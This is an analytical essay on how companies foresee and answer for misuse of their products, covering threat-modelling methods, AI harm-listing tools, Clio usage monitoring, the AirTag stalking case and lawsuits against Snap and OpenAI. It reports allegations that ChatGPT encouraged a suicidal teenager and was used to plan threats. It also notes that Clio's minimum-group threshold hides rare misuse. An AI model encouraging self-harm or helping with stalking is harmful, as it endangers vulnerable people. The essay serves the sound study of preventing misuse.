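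The institute then combined the methods. In this hybrid, a team brainstorms with the cards, writes hostile personas, discards the unlikely ones and records the rest in a standard form. The institute hoped the hybrid would miss no threats and produce no false ones, but at first tried it on only one scenario. *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* (Mead, 2021) reports that a later trial on a medium-sized real project produced no general conclusions. Discarding unlikely personas is the riskiest step because it depends on the team's sense of how common bad behaviour is, which the idealized-user assumption would distort.

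### The 30 per cent figure

Many companies use a simpler exercise called a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised. Before a project starts, team members imagine that it has already failed and write down why. In a 2007 Harvard Business Review article, Klein cited a 1989 experiment as evidence for the method, writing that imagining an event had already occurred made people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

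The experiment, by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, does not support the word "correctly", because the researchers counted and classified the reasons people gave but did not test whether they were right. The 30 per cent can therefore refer at most to the number of reasons. The researchers asked people to explain events, and varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain. People gave longer explanations, with more concrete incidents, when the event was certain. Moving it from the future to the past had little effect by itself.

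Asking a team to explain an imagined misuse as if it had already happened is useful for planning against misuse. "Someone has used our product to stalk a woman; how did he do it?" is probably a better question than "Could anyone misuse this?", because nobody can answer it with "no". But a team could produce 30 per cent more reasons without adding one that later proves true.

### Software that lists harms

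Since 2023, researchers have used language models to help imagine possible harms. In AHA!, a tool by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, a developer describes a planned AI system. The tool pairs possible failures with people the system might affect and turns each pair into a short, unfinished story, which crowd workers or a language model complete with a possible harm. The researchers examined 4,113 harms that the tool produced for five systems and interviewed nine professionals in responsible AI. Some found harms they thought they would otherwise have missed. They also warned that the work might shift from thinking of harms to reading through an enormous list of them. Because AHA! starts from a system that behaves badly, it suits malfunctions better than misuse of a system that works as intended.

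Farsight (2024) helps people who are building applications on top of language models. According to Rao and colleagues, it shows them news reports of related incidents and helps them explore possible risks and who might suffer from them. Its developers tested it on 42 people and found that they were better at identifying harms by themselves after using it. This is stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey because it measures what people could do without the tool. But the test covered harms that people could describe, and did not track which ones later occurred.

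Rao and several of the colleagues who surveyed the model cards on Hugging Face built RiskRAG (2025), which drafts the risk section of a model card using other developers' cards and the AI Incident Database. In a preliminary study, 50 developers preferred its reports to standard model cards, but these were a weak baseline because most risk sections on Hugging Face are unfilled templates. In a larger study, developers, designers and journalists who used the reports chose between AI models more carefully.

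RiskRAG's suggestions depend on its sources. Developers' cards rarely mention malicious use, so a tool that relied on the cards alone would repeat the omission. Adding the incident database should help, but the database also reflects what journalists choose to report. A misuse that has never made the news will be hard to find in either source.

The tests therefore mainly measured the length, variety or usefulness of the lists that AHA! and RiskRAG produced, and the ability of Farsight's users to write their own. None of the results measures how well the tools or their users predict actual misuse.

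Britain's AI Security Institute has built its scenarios from crimes that are already common. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) covers romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, which police and policy experts helped to choose. Romance fraud alone costs British victims about £106 million a year. The researchers divided each crime into six stages, from planning and research on the victim to avoiding detection and reaching more people. They wrote versions for people with few technical skills, people with many, and organised groups.

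Including the unskilled criminal corrects a mistake in earlier forecasts, which concentrated on sophisticated attackers. Choosing crimes by how common and costly they are also adds some evidence about demand, which a brainstorm lacks. But Mai and colleagues used the scenarios to measure how much help fourteen AI models would give, so their results don't show whether the method improves designers' predictions. The method would also be slow to pick up a new kind of crime, because it starts from existing ones.

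### A hypothetical photo editor

Suppose a social app with 10 million monthly users adds a feature that alters any photograph according to a typed instruction. (All figures here are invented.) The designers have three kinds of user in mind: a traveller removing strangers from a holiday picture, a parent brightening a birthday photo and a shopkeeper tidying up a picture of a lamp. In tests with people like these, the designers find that the feature sometimes lightens dark skin when the instruction didn't call for it. They expect this to affect 1 user in 100, and they make fixing it their top priority.

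They then add three hostile personas. A man whose girlfriend has left him wants to humiliate her with a fake nude. A fraudster wants pictures of damaged goods to support false refund claims, and faces for fake dating profiles. A bored teenager wants to make his friends laugh at a classmate. All three have valid accounts and use the feature as designed, so a STRIDE analysis might miss most of what they do. The Security Cards on revenge, money and boredom would fit them quite well.

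A persona has no number attached, so the designers have to estimate how many such users there will be. They also give each kind of victim a weight, in points, to reflect how badly that person is hurt:

| Source of harm | Share of users | People responsible | People hurt per month | Points per victim | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-tone fault | 1 in 100 | None | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
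| Hostile ex-partner | 1 in 20,000 | 500 | 500 | 100 | 50,000 |
| Fraudster | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 10 | 30,000 |
| Bored teenager | 1 in 500 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5 | 100,000 |

The designers are considering four safeguards. They think correcting the skin-tone fault would prevent 70 per cent of the harm it causes. Refusing to make sexual edits of real people would prevent 80 per cent of the harm from ex-partners and 50 per cent of the harm from teenagers. Removing a picture when the person in it asks would prevent 30 per cent of the harm from ex-partners and 40 per cent of the harm from teenagers. Limiting how many pictures a new account can make would prevent 60 per cent of the fraud. To value a safeguard, the designers multiply the harm from each source by the share the safeguard would prevent, then add the results. Refusing sexual edits, for example, is worth 0.8 × 50,000 + 0.5 ×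 100,000 = 90,000 points.

| Safeguard | Points saved, intended users only | Points saved, all users | Points saved if teenagers are ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the skin-tone fault | 70,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Refuse sexual edits of real people | 0 | 90,000 | 45,000 |
| Remove pictures on request | 0 | 55,000 | 19,000 |
| Limit new accounts | 0 | 18,000 | 18,000 |

If the designers consider only the intended users, three of the four safeguards look worthless. Once they add the hostile users, about 0.2 per cent of the total, refusing sexual edits becomes the priority. Correcting the skin-tone fault drops to second but is still well worth doing.

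The personas also improve the details of the safeguards. The ex-girlfriend may not use the app, so she needs a way to request removal from outside it, without an account. If the app already refuses sexual edits, some of the harm that removal would prevent never arises, so removal would save 23,000 points instead of 55,000. That still puts it ahead of the limit on new accounts.

The last column shows that the order depends heavily on the estimates. If only 1 user in 5,000 is a cruel teenager, the skin-tone fault returns to the top. If fraudsters are ten times as common as the designers think, limiting new accounts would save 180,000 points and should come first. The designers could not use the cards, the checklist or the personas to work out which estimate is right. The surge of images from Grok also suggests that the share of cruel teenagers is not fixed, because more teenagers will try it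 once they see their friends doing it.

The weights matter just as much, and they are moral judgements. Someone who counted a classmate's humiliation as 50 points instead of 5 would rank the teenagers far above every other source of harm.

Ranking threats early may be worthwhile even when the estimates are rough. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), an industrial case study, compared people who considered risk from the start of the analysis with people who left it until the end. Those who started with risk found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether each was feasible. The others finished sooner and found more medium- and low-priority threats, so a simple count could have favoured them. But the participants' judgements of which threats were high priority were forecasts, and the study did not check them against later attacks.

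### Predictions that nobody checked

Mead lists the lack of testing during real software development as a "universal weakness" of STRIDE, the Security Cards and hostile personas. The experiments compare people's lists of threats with an expert's list, a catalogue or another group's list, any of which may omit the same threats. If the professionals who wrote the reference answers had all overlooked non-consensual intimate imagery, as forecasters largely did in 2018 and 2019, a team that also overlooked it would have lost no marks.

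Researchers could run a better, though slow, experiment by recruiting companies that are about to launch similar features and randomly assigning half of their teams to use a method such as the Security Cards. The other half would spend the same amount of time discussing risks in their usual way. Each team would write down the kinds of misuse it expected, with a number and a date, and hand over a sealed copy. A year after launch, people who did not know which teams had used the method would compare the predictions with what had happened, counting both false alarms and misses.

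Companies would prevent some of the misuse they predicted by acting on their own predictions. The researchers could partly correct for this by counting attempts as well as successes. In the photo editor, each refused request for a sexual edit of a real person would be evidence of demand. Public incident reports would be a poor substitute for the companies' own records because the reports rarely specify which AI model the criminal used, as Mai and colleagues note.

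Testing the AI tools on old cases would be quicker but much less reliable. A language model that warns about secret lists of harassment targets on Twitter may be repeating 2017 news reports that were probably in its training data. A fair test would need to use features launched after the model's training ended and record its predictions before anyone had used those features.

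## Learning from early use and the legal duty to foresee misuse

A company that cannot predict how people will misuse its product can still learn about it by watching a small group of early users or asking people who already help victims. Courts and regulators can penalise a company for ignoring misuse it should have foreseen.

### Limited release

In a limited release, a company admits a few users, watches what they do, fixes what it can and then admits more. OpenAI did this with GPT-3. It kept a waiting list, reviewed what customers planned to build, capped how much they could generate and tested riskier uses with a few of them first. It dropped the waiting list once it felt able to detect misuse. The main evidence for the method is that it revealed misuse that OpenAI had not prepared for, such as the medical spam, but nobody compared the results with those of a similar model released to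 everyone at once.

A trial without misuse is only mildly reassuring, because misusers can be so rare that even a trial with thousands of users includes none. Early users are also not a random sample, since people who have given their name and a business plan have reason to behave. A small trial would also miss misuse that spreads by imitation, as the sexualized images from Grok did.

### Watching use without reading it

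Once a product has many users, its maker can look for patterns in what they do. Anthropic described a system for this, Clio, in December 2024. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. The model writes a title and description for each group.
4. Clio discards groups with too few users and shows analysts the rest.

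In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. On real traffic, it exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam. Each conversation looked harmless by itself, but the accounts used similarly worded requests.

The last step protects privacy but makes rare misuse harder to find. If the minimum were 100 users, analysts would never see a method used by only 60 stalkers. Clio also depends on access to the conversations, so it cannot help with a model people run on their own computers.

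Incident reports can cover what happens outside a company's own records, but it can be hard to decide what each report means. OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), an entry in a monitor that classifies news stories, attributes a boy's death to both the use of ChatGPT and its "malfunction or limitation". OpenAI blamed the boy's misuse. Anyone counting misuse from such a database would have to choose between the two accounts before a court had ruled.

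### Testing for abuse

Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in a January 2019 conference talk, *Abusability Testing*, that companies should test products for abuse before launch, much as they test for usability. An abuse tester would ask people to find an ex-partner's address or cheat a pensioner, rather than finish an ordinary task as in a usability test, and would record how far they got. Abuse testers would have to do the opposite of the testers at the company Woolgar studied, who steered people back towards normal behaviour.

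Such a test can take very little effort. New Design Congress describes a journalist who tried Snapchat's new map in 2017. The map showed a friend's location whenever she posted, and the journalist worked out within moments which building she lived in. Anyone at Snap could have run the same test before launch.

Advocates of abusability testing disagree about what it should cover. *Trust and Abusability Toolkit* defines abusability as the possibility of malicious people weaponising a system. *What is Abusability Testing and Why is it Necessary?* (nchi, 2020) also includes unintentional harm, which would make the test a general safety review. The journalist Bob Sullivan wants abuse testing to be compulsory and as routine as testing for security flaws, but admits in *Nonconsensual tracking* that "we are far from there right now". The evidence for the method is mostly examples like the Snapchat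 map, which show that a tester can find a serious flaw quickly, but not how often testers would miss one.

### Asking people who know the victims

People who work with abuse victims can draw on real cases instead of imagining an abuser. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Diana Freed and colleagues at Cornell held interviews and focus groups with 89 survivors and professionals. They found that abusers mostly used ordinary features. A man might own his partner's phone account, know her passwords or make her unlock the device, so a checklist built around intruders would largely miss him. Freed and colleagues called him a "UI-bound adversary", meaning an attacker who needs only the normal user interface.

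Julia Slupska, who researches technology and abuse, adapted the standard questions of threat modelling to abusers. In *Security Through Care* (2021), she begins by listing features, such as location tracking, that an abuser could take over. She also warns that safety guides for survivors can add "safety work" for people who are already overburdened. Mozilla Festival's *Abusability* (2021) similarly argues for changing the product instead of teaching victims to defend themselves against it.

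Some evidence suggests that this expertise finds real problems. In a 2019 study, a Cornell team examined the devices and accounts of 44 survivors and found possible spyware, compromised accounts or risky settings in 23 cases. But survivors who seek technical help are more likely than others to have a technical problem. Eva Galperin, who campaigns against stalking software, told Sullivan that nearly everyone seen by the support organisations she works with had suffered some technical abuse, but she called this evidence "purely anecdotal". Neither finding shows what share of a product's users will abuse it, though both describe how an abuser is likely to behave.

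### The AirTag

Apple's AirTag, a coin-sized tracker for keys and bags, went on sale on 30 April 2021 for $29. Any passing iPhone can pick up the tag's Bluetooth signal and send Apple an encrypted location that only the tag's owner can read. The tag therefore works almost anywhere people carry iPhones, which makes it useful both for finding a lost bag and for following someone.

Apple anticipated unwanted tracking and described two protections against it when it announced the AirTag. An iPhone would warn its user that someone else's AirTag was moving with them, and a tag that had been away from its owner for three days would make a sound when moved. Most rival trackers had nothing comparable at the time.

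Both protections had obvious gaps. People with Android phones got no automatic warning. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, let a colleague track him that May and found that the alarm was about 15 seconds of light chirping. The three-day clock also restarted whenever the tag came near its owner's phone. A man who lived with the woman he was tracking would reset the clock every evening, so the alarm would never sound.

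Apple then made a series of changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | Apple cut the three-day delay to a random period of 8 to 24 hours |
| December 2021 | It released an Android app that searched for tags only when the user asked |
| February 2022 | It announced a warning for new owners that tracking people without consent is a crime, and promised louder sounds and earlier alerts |
| May 2024 | Apple and Google introduced automatic warnings on both iPhones and Android phones under a shared standard |

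Android users had waited three years for Apple and Google's joint solution, although researchers in Darmstadt had released an app in August 2021 that scanned for trackers automatically. Some stalkers could still avoid detection. Sellers offered AirTags with disabled speakers, and in February 2022 the security researcher Fabian Bräunlein showed that a home-made tag that kept changing its identity could follow a consenting iPhone user for five days without triggering a warning.

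The news site Motherboard obtained records from eight American police departments covering eight months. Of the 150 reports that mentioned AirTags, 50 came from women who called the police because their phones warned them about a tag they did not own. These women knew about the tags because Apple's protection worked, so the records would miss many victims whose phones never warned them. The count may have risen partly because detection improved.

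Apple foresaw that AirTags could be used for stalking. It seems to have planned mainly for a stranger following an iPhone owner, and advocates for abused women could have described the more likely case of stalking by a partner at home. Apple has not published a pre-launch estimate, so it is unclear whether it underestimated that case or accepted it in order to launch.

Two women sued Apple in December 2022, and dozens of other people joined them. In March 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed most of the claims but let three plaintiffs continue with negligence and product liability claims under California law. He wrote that Apple might be right that the law did not require it to do more, but that he could not decide this so early in the case.

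### Who pays for the lesson

Apple improved the AirTag largely because people complained, which means it learned from harm to strangers. A woman with someone else's tag in her car was not a customer and had not agreed to take part in a trial. A smaller launch would have put fewer people at risk, but still without their consent.

Apple could at least change the software on phones and tags it had already sold. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot, because releasing a safer second version does not remove anyone's copy of the first. OpenAI made a related point in 2022 when it said its lessons applied mainly to developers who keep a model on their own servers and provide access to it. A developer who intends to publish weights could run the model that way for several months first. The trial would show what people ask for, but not what they could do after retraining the model and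 removing its safeguards. Developers who publish weights therefore have to rely mainly on testing before release.

### What producers should foresee

Safety law can hold a producer responsible for a danger it did not foresee but should have. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. A worker who takes the guard off a saw to save time is a typical example. He does not want to hurt anyone, so the legal term covers more than misuse intended to cause harm. The definition does not exclude malicious use, which can also be readily predictable.

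The EU's AI Act defines foreseeable misuse in nearly the same way, as use outside an AI system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment, must evaluate the risks from both intended use and such misuse, and take measures against them. They must also do this for any risks that monitoring reveals after release, so a single assessment before launch does not fulfil the duty.

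Those high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had different duties since August 2025. They must test their models against attack, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

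Victims will also find it easier to sue in Europe. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive requires courts to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether it is defective.

### Duties on platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act require online services to assess how people might use them to do harm.

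| | Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess risks | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Most services on which users share content, and search services, whatever their size |
| Main risks | Illegal content, and effects on rights, elections, public security, health and children | Illegal content, crimes that the service helps people commit, and harm to children |
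| When | Every year, and before adding features likely to have a critical effect on these risks | At the start, and before any significant change to the service |
| Largest fine | 6 per cent of worldwide turnover | 10 per cent of worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's duty covers legal speech that may distort an election, and platforms must consider deliberate manipulation by fake accounts. The British duty is narrower but also applies to small services, which can be as dangerous to their users as large ones. It also relies less on services imagining misuse for themselves, because Ofcom publishes a list of risk factors they must consider. EU platforms must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the results.

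Under either law, the company makes the assessment itself, and X's "low risk" rating for the spread of child abuse material shows how unreliable such an assessment can be. A company must consider how likely a harm is, but it does not have to give a figure that anyone could check a year later.

### The speed filter

Without a comparable statute, American courts have had to decide what a software designer should foresee. Snapchat used to offer a filter that printed the user's speed on a picture. In May 2017, a car carrying three young men in Wisconsin reached 123 miles an hour and hit a tree, killing all three. One of them had opened the filter shortly before the crash. Two of the families alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew this from news reports, a petition and earlier crashes.

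Snap relied on Section 230, an American law that protects online services from claims over what their users publish. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court rejected this defence because the families were suing Snap for designing a dangerous filter, and would have had the same complaint if nobody had posted a picture. The court did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash. Snap removed the filter a few weeks later.

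Georgia's highest court addressed foreseeability more directly in *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), in which a driver had allegedly been using the same filter when she hit another car. Snap argued that it had no duty to design against someone else's deliberate misuse. The court disagreed and held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks. Who misused the product and whether they did so deliberately are relevant to whether the risk was foreseeable, but neither automatically excuses the manufacturer.

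The filter was an easy case in one respect, because it had little use beyond amusement and Snap could delete it. Preventing a chatbot from discussing despair would also take help away from people who are in despair.

### ChatGPT in court

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI had instructed it to "assume best intentions". xAI similarly told Grok to assume good intent.

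In its November answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had shown signs of risk for years. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* (2025) quotes the most disputed passage, in which OpenAI blamed Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" for the death, to the extent that anything had caused it.

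Lawyers usually plead every available defence, so this list does not show what OpenAI believed. OpenAI's claim that the misuse was unforeseeable looks hard to prove. California's standard jury instructions excuse a producer only if the misuse was so "highly extraordinary" that the producer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI wrote in March 2022 that it had built software to detect text about self-harm, and its terms of use prohibited such use, so it cannot easily maintain that nobody could have expected it. OpenAI has a better argument about causation, since a boy who had been suicidal for years might have died without ChatGPT.

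"Misuse" is also an odd word for what Raine did. He was not trying to harm anyone else, and he counts as a misuser mainly because he broke OpenAI's terms. If a user's breach of the terms were enough to excuse a company, the company could avoid liability by prohibiting every dangerous use it could think of.

His parents' case is now part of a larger group of lawsuits. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court agreed in February to coordinate twelve of them. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). These rulings were procedural, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families who don't yet know whether the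 law can hold OpenAI responsible.

In May 2025 a federal court in Florida went further, treating Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, as a product and allowing a mother to sue over her son's suicide. The court limited the claims to defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". If a court agrees, plaintiffs will probably have to prove that OpenAI was careless, because strict liability, which requires no such proof, generally applies to products.

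Other lawsuits concern people who harmed someone else. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment, a claim more often made against someone who lends a car to a dangerous driver. She says her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs. OpenAI said it had suspended him on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months.

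When OpenAI designs ChatGPT, it can foresee that a few of its hundreds of millions of users will plan violence, but it usually cannot foresee which ones. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what a gunman at Florida State University planned in 2025, and so had no duty to warn anyone. That argument may defeat a claim that OpenAI should have called the police, but it does not answer a claim about ChatGPT's design. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of one victim is also contesting OpenAI's free-speech defence.

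OpenAI will find the argument harder to make about the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, because it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content and had not told the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people who were at the school filed thirty complaints in September.

In October eight American states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. This argument avoids much of the dispute over foreseeability, because a company can mislead its customers about safety whether or not it foresaw a particular death.

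### The case against broad liability

A general-purpose tool has so many uses that almost any crime involving it is foreseeable in hindsight. If producers had to pay for all the resulting damage, they might withdraw useful products. Suppose a tool gives 100 million people $10 of benefit each per year beyond what they pay for it, for a total of $1 billion. The company earns $100 million in annual profit, and misusers do $200 million of damage a year. If the company had to pay for all of that damage, it would lose $100 million a year and might close the tool. The public would then lose $1 billion of annual benefit to avoid $200 million of harm.

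The company might instead raise the tool's price by a dollar or two, unless the tool is free, as many open models are. It might also make the tool refuse anything risky. A chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide would be easier to defend in court, but it would cut off people who were using it to find help.

The argument is much weaker against a duty to take reasonable precautions. If a $5 million safeguard would prevent half the damage in this example, the company should pay for it. A court that held the company liable only for leaving out the safeguard would give it no reason to shut down the tool. The three plaintiffs whose claims survived Apple's motion objected to particular weaknesses in the AirTag's protections, not to Apple's decision to sell a tracker.

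AI companies may reply that nobody knows which safeguards would have worked. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. A plaintiff may therefore struggle to show that a different design would have prevented a particular answer. Some precautions avoid this difficulty, since a company can close an account or end a conversation without understanding how the model chose its words.
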